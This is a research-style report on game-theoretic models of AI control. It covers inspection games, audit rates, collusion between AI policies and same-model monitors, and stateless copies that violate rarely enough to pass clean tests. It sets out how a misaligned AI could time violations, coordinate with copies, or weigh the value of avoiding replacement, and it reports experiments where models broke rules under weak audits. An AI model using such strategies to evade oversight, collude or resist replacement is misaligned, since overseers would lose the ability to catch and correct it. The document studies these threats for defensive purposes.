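# Game-theoretic models of AI control when AI instances can coordinate

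## The players, their aims and what it means to coordinate

AI control is the part of AI safety research that studies how people can use AI systems safely even if some of those systems work against them. It complements alignment research, which is meant to give AI systems the right aims. An early statement of the idea, *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, from the non-profit Redwood Research, called on AI companies to adopt safety measures that would prevent unacceptable outcomes even if the models deliberately tried to defeat those measures.

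Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It suits AI control because a capable system that worked against its operators would adapt to their checks. A routine that catches careless errors may do little against a system that knows the routine. The analysis gets harder with several AI systems, since a group acting together can do things its members could not do separately.

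### Overseer, policy and monitor

The overseer is the person or organisation that deploys the AI systems and sets the rules for checking their work. The policy is the AI system that does the task, such as writing software. The term comes from machine learning, where it means a rule that selects actions. The monitor is a second AI system that reads the policy's work and reports to the overseer. A violation is any act by the policy that the overseer wants to prevent, such as deliberately planting a flaw in a program. Control researchers also borrow two terms from security exercises. The blue team is the overseer's side, and the red team consists of the AI instances that are assumed to work against it.

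Phuong (2025), in *AI Control*, expected that within a few years AI companies would run agents for days at a time with access to sensitive internal systems, and in numbers too large for meaningful human oversight. She therefore put automated monitoring near the centre of her proposals. The overseer can still have a share of the outputs checked by a method it trusts, such as slow reading by human experts. This share, called the audit rate, is low because such checks are expensive.

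The AI monitor that does the rest of the checking has to understand the work well enough to see what is wrong with it, and a weaker model may miss a subtle flaw in difficult work. Few systems are as capable as a leading policy, and the obvious candidates are the policy itself and its close relatives from the same developer. Copies are also cheap, because developers can spread the vast cost of training one system over millions of instances, or running copies (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*). So the monitor is often the same model as the policy under different instructions. An overseer who distrusts that arrangement can use an older, weaker model instead, but it will miss more flaws.

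Many instances are stateless, meaning they don't remember earlier runs or know what other instances have done. This limits what they can arrange among themselves, though less than one might think.

Two quantities measure how well the overseer does. Safety is the probability that the checks catch a violation before it does harm. Usefulness is the share of honest work that the checks neither block nor delay. An overseer who blocks everything has perfect safety but no usefulness, so the interesting results concern the tradeoff between them.

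### A small game

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for every combination of actions: a number that stands for how good the result is for that player. Suppose that the policy has written two files and the overseer has time to check only one. The policy plants a flaw in one of them. A flaw in file A would do 3 units of harm and a flaw in file B would do 1 unit, unless the overseer checks that file and removes it. (This is an own example, and its numbers come from no source.)

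| Harm done | Overseer checks A | Overseer checks B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy plants the flaw in A | 0 | 3 |
| Policy plants the flaw in B | 1 | 0 |

Each entry is the policy's payoff, and the overseer's payoff is its negative. This makes the game zero-sum, meaning that one side gains exactly what the other loses.

An overseer that always checks A loses 1 unit, because the policy targets B, and one that always checks B loses 3. The overseer does better with a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. If it checks A with probability *q*, a flaw in A does 3(1 − *q*) units of expected harm and a flaw in B does *q*. These are equal when *q* = 3/4, and the expected harm is then 3/4 of a unit wherever the flaw is. If the policy picks A with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4, the overseer expects to lose 3/4 of a unit whichever file it checks. Neither side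 can improve its expected result by changing only its own strategy, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The policy usually targets B, the less damaging file, because the overseer usually checks A.

Commitment means fixing and announcing a strategy before the other side chooses. In this game the overseer can publish its odds of 3 to 1 without losing anything, because the policy gets 3/4 of a unit either way. The overseer only has to hide the outcome of each draw. The same holds for every finite zero-sum game by the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. In games that aren't zero-sum, the overseer can do better by announcing first than by keeping quiet.

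### Why the overseer assumes the worst

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes control as a conservative stance. Its researchers assume that a model might be scheming and design protections for that possibility, rather than relying on training to make the model safe. Phuong makes the stronger assumption that all the models are actively misaligned, and treats alignment as the first layer of defence and control as the second.

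The reason is that an overseer sees outputs but cannot reliably verify aims. A policy with good aims and one that is waiting for a better opportunity may produce identical work on every test so far, so the overseer cannot tell from a clean record which one it has.

The two-file game shows the assumption's benefit and its drawback. By checking A three-quarters of the time, the overseer limits its expected loss to 3/4 of a unit against any policy, without needing to know whether the policy is hostile, introduces flaws by accident, or is honest and introduces none. But against a policy whose flaws fall in A and B equally often, checking A every time would reduce the expected loss to half a unit, so the cautious strategy loses a quarter of a unit more than it has to (own example again). If the policy is honest, the effort of checking is wasted because there are no flaws to find.

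These assumptions describe a worst case and make no claim about any particular model. Two people who disagree about how likely a model is to be hostile can therefore use the same worst-case calculation.

An analyst who assumes that every AI instance in a group would work against the overseer must also decide how much the instances would coordinate. A monitor drawn from the same model as the policy may add very little if the red team is allowed perfect coordination, but it can look excellent if the red team is allowed none. How much coordination to allow is a matter of degree, and it is arguably the most consequential choice in the whole analysis.

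### Three degrees of coordination

Game theorists call this an adversarial team game, in which several players with the same payoff face one opponent. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) distinguishes three cases by when the teammates can communicate.

In the first case, the teammates cannot communicate. Each has its own mixed strategy and makes its own random draws. They may want the same result and still fail to match, just as two people who want to meet can end up in different cafés if each tosses a coin to choose between the two.

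In the second case, team members can agree on a plan before the game but cannot talk once it has begun. The plan may include shared randomness, where the team lists several joint plans, picks one by lottery, and tells each member its own part. The two people now toss a single coin together beforehand, so they always end up in the same café, but an outsider still cannot predict which. *Coordination in Adversarial Sequential Team Games via Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the card game bridge as an example. Two defenders play as a team against the declarer, and they may agree on conventions beforehand but may not discuss their cards at the table.

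In the third situation, teammates can exchange messages during play and act on what the others have just seen. Celli and Gatti illustrate the difference with a "spy", a player who observes the opponent's move but never has a choice to make. A spy can help a team a great deal if she can tell her teammates what she sees during the game, but she is of no use to a team that can only plan beforehand.

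More communication never hurts the team. Anything that it can achieve by planning beforehand it can also achieve with messages, and anything that it can achieve without communicating it can also achieve with a plan. Writing *v* for the team's payoff under best play, Celli and Gatti get

*v*(messages) ≥ *v*(plan) ≥ *v*(neither).

They prove that the gaps can be arbitrarily large, but the loss from having no messages was extremely small in the random games on which they tested their algorithms.

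A team can also be treated as a single player. If its members can exchange messages, they pool everything they see, and Celli and Gatti show that the problem reduces to a game between two players who both remember everything. If the members share only a plan, the equivalent player has imperfect recall. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) describes this player as a coordinator that makes every teammate's moves. When it moves for one member, it cannot use what it knew when it moved for another. A model is in a similar position if its stateless instances each make one decision and have no information about the rest.

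### What copies may share without a message

Two instances of one model have the same trained parameters, so they tend strongly to draw the same conclusions from the same material. Hammond and colleagues note that two decisions can become correlated only if information passes between the systems that make them, but that this information may come from a common cause instead of a message. Training is such a cause, so copies that have never agreed on a plan might behave as though they had, because each works out the same one.

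*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to examine coordination between copies of an AI system. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so the standard analysis has both defect. But an AI system that faces a copy of itself could reason that the copy will probably choose as it does. The likely results are then 3 each or 1 each, which gives the system a reason to cooperate. Philosophers have argued about this inference since the 1960s. Evidential decision theorists accept it, while causal decision theorists reject it because one player's choice does not cause the other's. It is also unclear which theory trained systems tend to follow. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite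 one common learning method that produces behaviour closer to the causal theory, and others that researchers have devised to produce evidential behaviour. They add that a copy may not know which copy it is, and that this uncertainty can also favour cooperation.

How much that dispute matters depends on the aims we assume the instances have. If each instance cares only about its own run, it has an incentive to defect, and cooperation within a red team might fail. If all the instances want the same state of the world, as in a team game, none has an incentive to defect, and each only has to predict what the others will do.

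Shared randomness is harder to get. Identical parameters give two instances the same probabilities but not the same random draw. Two instances that independently pick file A with probability 1/4 and file B with probability 3/4 choose the same file in only 10 cases out of 16 (own example). To match every time while staying unpredictable, they would need a varying signal that both can see. They could instead follow a fixed rule, but the overseer also has the model and could in principle run more copies to learn the rule. A policy and a monitor also read different instructions and text, so even a shared disposition may not lead them to compatible choices. The third degree of coordination, exchanging messages, requires a channel, so copies lack it when the overseer has closed every channel, however alike they are.

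### What counts as collusion

Coordination is a neutral term for choosing actions jointly, through a shared plan, shared randomness or messages. For example, a monitor and a policy coordinate when they divide a task sensibly, which the overseer welcomes. Researchers call bad coordination "collusion", but they disagree about what makes it bad.

Hammond and colleagues summarise the ordinary meaning of collusion as secretive cooperation between some parties at the expense of others, usually in breach of a law, rule or ethical standard. Economists call collusion explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they do not. Requiring secrecy is useful because hidden coordination should worry overseers most, as long as they can stop whatever they see, and because concealment gives investigators something definite to look for. But the requirement excludes systems that work against the overseer openly,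 and it fits awkwardly with copies that never made an agreement and so have none to hide.

Hammond and colleagues drop it and define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. They doubt that one can ascribe intent to simple systems such as trading algorithms, and they expect the line between explicit and tacit collusion to blur for agents whose communication may look nothing like ours. They also include agents whose interests coincide from the start, whereas the classic cases involve rivals, such as firms that ought to compete on price. This matters for control because instances of one model may have no rivalry to overcome. The weakness of the definition is that people may disagree about which cooperation is unwanted, so the same conduct can count as collusion for one observer and not for another.

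Others have looked for a more precise test of collusion. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, also speak of undesired cooperation, but say collusion is usually defined as a coordinated deviation from prescribed rules or norms to gain an advantage at others' expense. This definition works where someone has written the rules down. They still list the boundary between collusion and useful cooperation as an open problem, and warn that heavy penalties could deter agents from legitimate teamwork. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a coalition with side goals lowers a group's result below what full cooperation would have achieved, which requires a joint goal that can be scored. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* tests whether interaction with other agents makes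 an agent depart from its assigned role. This test suits a monitor well because a monitor's role is explicit.

The most formal attempt is that of Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*. They work with partially observable stochastic games, in which play runs over many steps, the situation changes with the players' actions and with chance, and each player sees only part of it. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, restate the definition in full. Let *U*ᵢ(π) be the total reward that player *i* can expect when everyone follows the joint strategy π, with later rewards counting for less. A second joint strategy π′ is weakly collusive relative to π, for a group of at least two colluders against a separate group of one or more victims, if

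- *U*ⱼ(π′) > *U*ⱼ(π) for every colluder *j*, and
- *U*ᵢ(π′) < *U*ᵢ(π) for every victim *i*.

Strong collusion also requires that both π and π′ be Nash equilibria. No part of the definition involves secrecy, intention or communication. Foxabbott and colleagues left out secrecy and intention on purpose, because the harm is the same without them.

Weak collusion is then only a comparison of payoffs, so it includes some odd cases. A monitor that overlooks a violation through incompetence could count as a weak colluder if the result happens to benefit both it and the policy. The classification also depends heavily on the baseline π. If the baseline is a monitor that stays silent, then an honest report that benefits the monitor and overseer and thwarts the policy makes the monitor and overseer colluders and the policy their victim. The equilibrium condition in strong collusion excludes some of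 these accidental cases, but Zeng and Rudzicz chose not to test it because language models need not play equilibria and checking would require an analysis they did not perform.

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, object to defining collusion by payoffs. They argue that it is unclear whether language models have coherent preferences, and that a definition built on preferences brings back the intention that Foxabbott and colleagues meant to leave out. Agents may also switch between colluder and victim during a game. Rose, Cullen and colleagues instead define collusion as occurring when members of a group have communicated, directly or through others, and the group then takes actions that an outside party, such as the platform's operator, classes as harmful. Ideally they would also require that the harm would not have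 happened without the communication, but an investigator can seldom rerun events to check this, so they require only a correlation.

This definition is easier to apply to real logs, but its communication requirement is a drawback for control. Rose and colleagues count watching another agent's past actions as communication. However, if two copies had seen nothing of each other and both acted against the overseer only because training left them alike, they would be coordinating rather than colluding. Hammond and colleagues would say the same pair was colluding if their conduct amounted to cooperation, and Foxabbott and colleagues would look only at who gained and who lost.

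Economic theory offers another definition. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) defines collusion as players keeping their payoffs above the Nash equilibrium level while a third party's welfare falls below its own equilibrium level, and enforcing this by punishing any player who deviates. The equilibrium provides the baseline for identifying collusion. But punishment requires repeated interaction and a memory of what each player did. Stateless instances have neither, so a red team made up of them would have to coordinate without punishment.

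The broad sense of collusion is the useful one for an overseer. In this sense, collusion is coordination between AI systems that the overseer does not want, whether secret or open and with or without messages. The definition can rely on the overseer's wishes because the game's payoffs already include them.

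## One overseer and one agent: the inspection game

The simplest model of oversight has one overseer and one agent, so it involves no coordination between agents. The overseer checks some of the agent's work, and the agent either follows the rules or breaks them. In the two-file game above, the policy always planted a flaw and chose only where to put it. Here the agent can also choose not to plant one, so an audit can deter a violation as well as catch one.

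### A model from the Cold War

Game theorists call this setting, with one overseer and one agent, an inspection game. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) describes the players as an inspectorate, which verifies that certain rules are kept, and an operator, which may have an interest in breaking them. The inspectorate has too few resources to check everything, and an operator that breaks the rules does so strategically.

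The first of these games concerned arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied an inspector who could examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. He wrote for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, where Ikle (1960) had already argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection would not deter a state unless it feared consequences that outweighed its gains, a point that matters a good deal for AI systems.

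Early work on inspection games, from about 1961 to 1968, dealt mainly with the test ban, according to *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996). The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons then shifted attention to keeping account of nuclear material. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), also lists financial auditing and environmental surveillance as uses.

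### One task and one decision

Suppose the agent gains *g* from a violation if the overseer misses it and loses *c* if the overseer catches it. An audit lowers the overseer's payoff by *a*, and the harm from a missed violation lowers it by *H*, which is larger than *a*. Assume for now that an audit always catches a violation in time to prevent the harm. Each cell below lists the agent's payoff first and the overseer's second.

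| | Overseer audits | Overseer does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent violates | −*c*, −*a* | *g*, −*H* |
| Agent complies | 0, −*a* | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the overseer always audits, the agent complies. But if the agent always complies, the overseer would rather save the resources that auditing takes, and once it stops auditing, the agent would rather violate. Then the overseer wants to audit again. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) explains that because one side always wants to switch, the only equilibrium has both sides choosing at random.

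Let *q* be the probability of an audit. A violation then brings the agent (1 − *q*)*g* − *qc* on average, and compliance brings it nothing. The agent is indifferent between them when

*q* = *g*/(*g* + *c*).

Let *p* be the probability of a violation. An audit costs the overseer *a* whatever the agent does, and going without one costs *pH* on average. The overseer is indifferent when

*p* = *a*/*H*.

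In an example made up for this report, *g* = 1, *c* = 9, *a* = 1 and *H* = 1,000. The overseer then audits 10% of outputs, and the agent commits violations in 0.1% of all outputs.

The overseer's audit rate depends only on the agent's payoffs, and the agent's violation rate depends only on the overseer's, because a player randomises only if the other player's behaviour makes both of its options equally good. An audit rate above 10% would make the agent comply every time, and a rate below 10% would make it violate every time. That threshold depends on what the agent stands to gain and lose, not on what the overseer gives up by auditing.

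The same reasoning explains why violations become rare when the harm is large. One unseen violation is as bad for the overseer as a thousand audits, so if violations were more common than one in a thousand, the overseer would audit everything and the agent would stop. With *H* = 1,000,000, the threshold would be one in a million.

Rare violations are not the same as safety, however. The expected harm per output is *p*(1 − *q*)*H*, which equals *a*(1 − *q*), or 0.9 in the example. *H* has dropped out. A thousandfold increase in the harm from each violation makes violations a thousand times rarer and leaves the average harm where it was. Adding the cost of the audits brings the overseer's total loss to exactly 1 per output, as much as if it audited everything. (An agent without memory may also violate rarely, for quite different reasons, which the next section takes up.)

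A harsher penalty lowers the audit rate but not the violation rate. If *c* rises from 9 to 99, the audit rate falls from 10% to 1%, but the agent still violates in 0.1% of cases, and slightly more of the violations succeed. Kolokoltsov and colleagues credit this result to the political scientist George Tsebelis, who applied inspection games to crime. In their own model, a bigger fine does reduce violations, because the inspector collects the fine and therefore has more reason to inspect. The overseer of an AI system collects no fine, but it may learn something valuable from catching a violation. If a catch is worth *B* to the overseer, the violation rate falls to *a*/(*H* + *B*).

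Real audits also miss some violations. If an audit detects a violation only with probability λ, both equilibrium rates are divided by λ. In the example, λ = 50% doubles them to 20% and 0.2%. Below λ = 10%, even auditing every output would not deter the agent, however cheap the monitor is to run.

### Dresher's game over time

An agent that works for days can choose when to misbehave, and an overseer with a limited number of inspections has to decide when to use them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) presents Dresher's solution to this problem and extends it.

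In the smallest interesting case there are two periods and one inspection. The agent can violate at most once and can see whether the overseer has used the inspection. The overseer gets +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if none occurs, and the agent gets the negative of this. The overseer's payoffs in the first period are as follows.

| | Agent waits | Agent violates |
|---|---|---|
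| Overseer inspects now | −1 | +1 |
| Overseer saves the inspection | 0 | −1 |

The right-hand column shows the result of a violation in the first period. The left-hand column depends on what happens in the second period. If the overseer has inspected and found nothing, it has no inspection left, so the agent violates safely in the second period and the overseer gets −1. If the overseer has saved its inspection, it can inspect in the second period, so the agent complies and the result is 0.

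Suppose the overseer inspects in the first period with probability *p*. Its expected payoff is −*p* if the agent waits and *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 if the agent violates. These are equal at *p* = 1/3, where both are −1/3. This is the value of the game, the average payoff the overseer can guarantee itself. The agent violates in the first period with the same probability, 1/3. The overseer therefore catches a violation with probability 1/9 and misses one with probability 4/9, and no violation happens with probability 4/9 (own calculation).

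The overseer inspects early only a third of the time because an unused inspection forces the agent to behave in the last period. Once the inspection has been used, the agent can misbehave without being inspected.

For longer games, von Stengel uses a recursion, which solves each game by means of shorter ones. Let *v*(*n*, *m*) be the value with *n* periods and *m* inspections left. If *m* is at least *n*, the overseer can inspect every period and the value is 0. If *m* = 0, the agent violates freely and the value is −1. In all other cases the first period is again a game with four cells. The cells for a violation still hold +1 and −1, but the cells for waiting now hold the values of the games that would follow: *v*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) if the overseer inspects and *v*(*n* − 1, *m*) if it does not. Solving this small game gives

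*v*(*n*, *m*) = [*v*(*n* − 1, *m*) + *v*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)] / [2 + *v*(*n* − 1, *m*) − *v*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)].

So the two-period values yield the three-period ones, and so on upwards. Dresher also found a direct formula. Write C(*n*, *i*) for the number of ways to choose *i* periods out of *n*. Then

*v*(*n*, *m*) = −C(*n* − 1, *m*) / [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)].

The first few values are these (own calculation from the formula).

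| | 1 inspection | 2 inspections | 3 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 periods | −1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 periods | −1/2 | −1/7 | 0 |
| 4 periods | −3/5 | −3/11 | −1/15 |

The overseer randomises so that the agent is indifferent between violating now and waiting. The agent therefore does equally well if it always waits until the inspections have run out, in which case it succeeds exactly when they run out with at least one period left. The value of −1/3 means that the overseer has a one-in-three chance of using up its inspections too early. This risk shrinks in longer games with the same share of inspected periods. With inspections for half of the periods, the overseer's expected loss is 0.33 for two periods, 0.20 for ten and 0.15 for twenty (own calculation).

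Von Stengel also lets the agent violate several times. An overseer normally doesn't know whether a violation took place in a period it didn't inspect, but he proves that it can choose the best inspection probability without knowing. That probability depends only on how many periods and inspections remain, provided that the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the agent would have gained from it. With three periods and one inspection, the overseer inspects the first period with probability 1/4 whether the agent intends one violation or two. This is useful for AI control, where nobody can count undetected violations.

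But the agent has to remember how many inspections it has seen. A single long-running agent might manage this, but a fresh stateless instance could not.

### What an announcement is worth

In both calculations so far, each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, instead let the inspector announce its mixed strategy in advance. The other side cannot do the same, because it has already promised to comply and can hardly threaten openly to break its word. An AI system is in much the same position, because an overseer would presumably stop using a system that announced its intention to violate.

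In the one-shot example, suppose the overseer commits to auditing 10.1% of outputs. A violation would bring the agent 0.899 − 0.909 = −0.01 on average, so it complies. The overseer loses 0.101 per output to auditing and suffers no harm from violations. Without the commitment it lost 1 per output, so committing cuts its losses by about nine-tenths while raising the audit rate by 0.1 percentage points.

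The saving is possible because the announcement binds the overseer. Once the agent complies every time, each audit wastes money, and an overseer free to change its mind would start to skip audits. The agent would anticipate this, and the two would return to the original equilibrium. The overseer therefore needs what von Stengel calls a roulette wheel, a random device with a verifiable probability that decides when to inspect. For AI systems, the overseer could build the random draw into the software that releases the outputs, so that staff under pressure to save time don't make the decision.

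Commitment can also help the overseer when the game lasts several periods. It gains nothing in the zero-sum version of Dresher's game, as the minimax theorem requires. But Maschler's inspector would rather see no violation than catch one, since any violation means that the inspection regime has failed. Suppose that the overseer's payoff for a caught violation is -1/2 instead of 1, and that the game with two periods and one inspection is otherwise unchanged. The overseer's expected loss is then 2/3 without commitment, by von Stengel's formulas, and 1/3 with it (own example). The overseer inspects with the same probabilities in both cases, but with commitment the agent complies as long as an inspection remains and violates only if the overseer has none left.

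*Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter in a textbook on verification, treats announced strategies as central to analysing deterrence. Inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases, and a model that assumes a violation will occur can't explain why they comply.

Under commitment, though, a small error in the audit rate can greatly increase the overseer's loss. If the overseer in the example announces 9.9% instead of 10.1%, the agent expects a small gain from each violation and violates every time. The overseer's loss jumps from 0.1 to about 901 per output. A careful overseer would leave a margin. An audit rate of 20% deters any agent for which *c* is more than four times *g*, and the overseer then loses only 0.2 per output. But the overseer needs some idea of *c* and *g* to choose the margin.

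### What an AI system stands to lose

A state that breaks a treaty risks sanctions, and a tax evader risks a fine. It is much less clear what *c* is for an AI system, which has no money to pay a fine. The overseer can shut it down, retrain it or restrict its access, but these are penalties only if the system prefers to avoid them and they would not have happened anyway.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) base an argument on that last condition in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They consider AI systems that are about as capable as humans and have long-term goals that differ from their owners'. A company's first incentive is to switch off or reprogram such a system as soon as the company has a better-aligned replacement. The system expects this however it behaves, so the threat of further sanctions does little to deter it.

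In the inspection game, the overseer must audit an agent more often if the agent is likely to be replaced even when it behaves. Suppose that staying in use is worth 9 to the agent, but that the overseer will replace it with probability *r* even if it behaves. The agent then loses only (1 − *r*) × 9 on average when the overseer catches it. With *g* = 1 as before, the audit rate needed to deter it is 10% if *r* = 0, 53% if *r* = 0.9, and 100% if *r* = 1 (own example). AI companies replace their models often, so *r* may well be high for a model that cares about staying in use.

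Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems something to lose by letting them own property, make contracts and sue, so that peaceful trade is worth more to them than conflict. In the inspection game, this would raise *c*. The proposal would require a large change in the law, and it depends on the systems having stable goals and planning far ahead.

If the instances all want the same state of the world, and a single discovery would lead the overseer to withdraw the whole model, then an instance that commits a violation risks every other instance's opportunities as well as its own. Shared aims would then make deterrence easier, but the overseer has to be willing to carry out the threat. Withdrawing a lucrative model is expensive, and a company might prefer to treat the violation as an isolated fault. Ikle's question about what a state would do after detecting a violation applies here too.

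Training can impose another kind of penalty. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI "solver" and an AI auditor as players in an inspection game. An incentive here is just a training signal that makes a behaviour more probable, and the paper does not assume that the model thinks about rewards. At equilibrium, as is usual in inspection games, the solver's rewards and penalties determine how often the auditor checks, while the auditor's rewards determine how often the solver behaves well. A stiffer penalty for the solver therefore weakens the auditor's incentive to check. An overseer avoids this problem if it audits at random at a fixed rate, but not if it leaves the decision to a trained monitor. Training also does not reliably settle at the equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards as it proceeds.

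They tested this with two copies of a small language model, one that wrote programs or abstained and one that looked for bugs. With adaptive rewards, wrong programs fell from 62% of all samples to 29%, while with fixed rewards they stayed at about 60%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and on a separate set of problems the improved solver abstained so often that it scored lower overall than the original model. The result shows that penalties in training can change behaviour. But the violations were programming errors, which are very different from deliberate sabotage, and the present version of a model wouldn't necessarily try to avoid a penalty that changes the next version.

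*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how language models respond when a prompt describes audits and fines. Twelve models acted as purchasing assistants under a regulation that required buying from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, five models stayed at 100% compliance and seven complied less often. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%, and Gemma 4 31B from 100% to 48%.

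A player who cared only about money would have violated in both conditions, and more readily in the first. The models that complied without a penalty were therefore not responding to deterrence, and under a weak threat some of them stopped following a rule and weighed the expected fine against the gain. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of day-care centres in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. The company, not the model, would have paid the fine in the experiment, so the results are only weak evidence about *c*. But they suggest that announcing a low audit rate can be worse than announcing nothing.

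Models may also fail to work out what an audit rule implies. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), language models chose between honest and misleading reports. When a table listed the expected payoffs, they nearly always chose the report with the highest expected payoff, whether or not it was honest. They chose the truthful report much less often when they had only a description of the audit rule. An overseer trying to deter current models may therefore have to spell out the consequences, though these may not influence the models' choices outside an experiment.

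As *c* approaches zero, the threshold *g*/(*g* + *c*) approaches 100%, so partial audits no longer deter the agent, whether or not the overseer announces the rate. Von Stengel's model includes a case like this, in which a caught violation ends the game but carries no further penalty. The overseer then does best to make every choice of *m* periods out of *n* equally likely, and a single violation escapes with probability 1 − *m*/*n*. With two periods and one inspection, half of all violations succeed. Audits still help in proportion to their number, so checking 10% of the outputs stops 10% of the violations. Timing also becomes critical, because a review months later may deter an agent that fears the result but does nothing to stop one that faces no penalty.

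## Many copies without memory: why the worst case is a rare violation

The agent in Dresher's game has to count inspections, which stateless instances that each do a single task cannot do. As a group, they can still commit violations so rarely that a long series of tests finds none, and the overseer can calculate how likely that result is.

### One player that forgets

Instances with the same parameters choose with the same probabilities on tasks that look alike, and none of them has information about what the others have done. Game theorists can therefore replace the group with one player that acts many times and immediately forgets each action. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) give this as one reason to study forgetful AI agents, since people may run the same source code in many places and it can be useful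 to treat the copies as one agent. This works if the instances have the same goal. They can run in parallel or one after another, since in both cases they have no information about each other's actions.

Such a player has imperfect recall. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds. A player is forgetful if it no longer knows what it observed or chose earlier, and absent-minded if it doesn't even know whether it has already made a decision. Stateless instances are absent-minded, because an instance can't tell whether it is the first or the thousandth.

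Developers may have good reasons to make an AI system forget. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a medical system that looks for blood donors and has to delete what it learned about unsuitable candidates. Safety testing is another reason. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) points out that an overseer can run many copies of a system in parallel, or reset one copy to the same initial state after each test. Forgetting by design is also easier to model than human forgetting, because it follows known rules.

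### The absentminded driver

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published the standard example in 1997. In the version Fox and colleagues use, a motorway has two exits that look the same, and a driver who reaches either one can't remember whether she has already passed the other. Taking the first exit is worth 0 to her, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

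With a memory she would pass the first exit, take the second and get 4. Without one, she must follow the same rule at both. If the rule is always to exit, she gets 0, and if it is always to drive on, she gets 1. Now suppose that she drives on with probability *p*, making a fresh random draw at each exit. She takes the second exit with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and passes both with probability *p*², so her expected payoff is

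4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Randomising therefore gets her a third more than the best fixed rule.

A lone decision maker with full memory never needs to randomise. The expected payoff of a lottery over several plans is the average of their payoffs, and at least one plan does as well as that average, so she can choose that plan. But the absentminded driver can benefit from randomising separately at each exit, because she will then sometimes drive on and then exit, which no fixed rule can make her do. A single coin toss before the journey wouldn't help, because it would only choose between always exiting and always driving on. She needs separate draws so that her two choices can differ, whereas the two people who wanted to meet in a café needed a shared coin to make theirs match.

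Her situation also creates a puzzle. Suppose she plans to always drive on, which is worth 1. When she reaches an exit, she may think it equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving is worth (0 + 4)/2 = 2 on average. That seems to be a reason to leave, although she has learned nothing she didn't expect when she made her plan. But if she reasons this way at every exit, she leaves at the first one and gets 0.

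Some ways of reasoning avoid the conflict. Suppose she plans to drive on with probability 2/3. She then reaches the first exit on every journey and the second on two-thirds of journeys, so when she is at an exit, it is the first with probability 3/5. Leaving now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Driving on now and then following her plan is also worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5, so she has no reason to change the plan (own calculation). Chen and colleagues assume that a strategic AI system reasons in one of these consistent ways. A real system might not, but the bound in the next example does not depend on how it reasons.

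### How much a clean test record proves

The following model is an own example. An overseer runs a model on *m* tests and then, if it has seen no violation, uses the model for *n* real tasks. The model cannot tell the tests from the real tasks, and the overseer sees every violation that occurs in a test. Each instance violates with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all the tests are clean and at least one violation follows is

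(1 − *p*)^*m* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*].

If *p* is high, the tests will almost certainly expose the model. If *p* is extremely low, the tests will probably be clean, but so will the deployment. The worst case for the overseer lies in between. To find it, write *x* for (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance of a deployment without violations, and *r* for *m*/*n*, the number of tests per real task. The chance of clean tests is then *x*^*r*, and the whole expression becomes *x*^*r*(1 − *x*). Setting its derivative to zero gives *x* = *r*/(1 + *r*), so the highest possible chance is

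(*r*/(1 + *r*))^*r* × 1/(1 + *r*).

The table shows some values for a deployment of 10,000 tasks (own calculation).

| Tests per real task (*r*) | Tests | Worst violation rate | Chance of clean tests | Chance of clean tests and then a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
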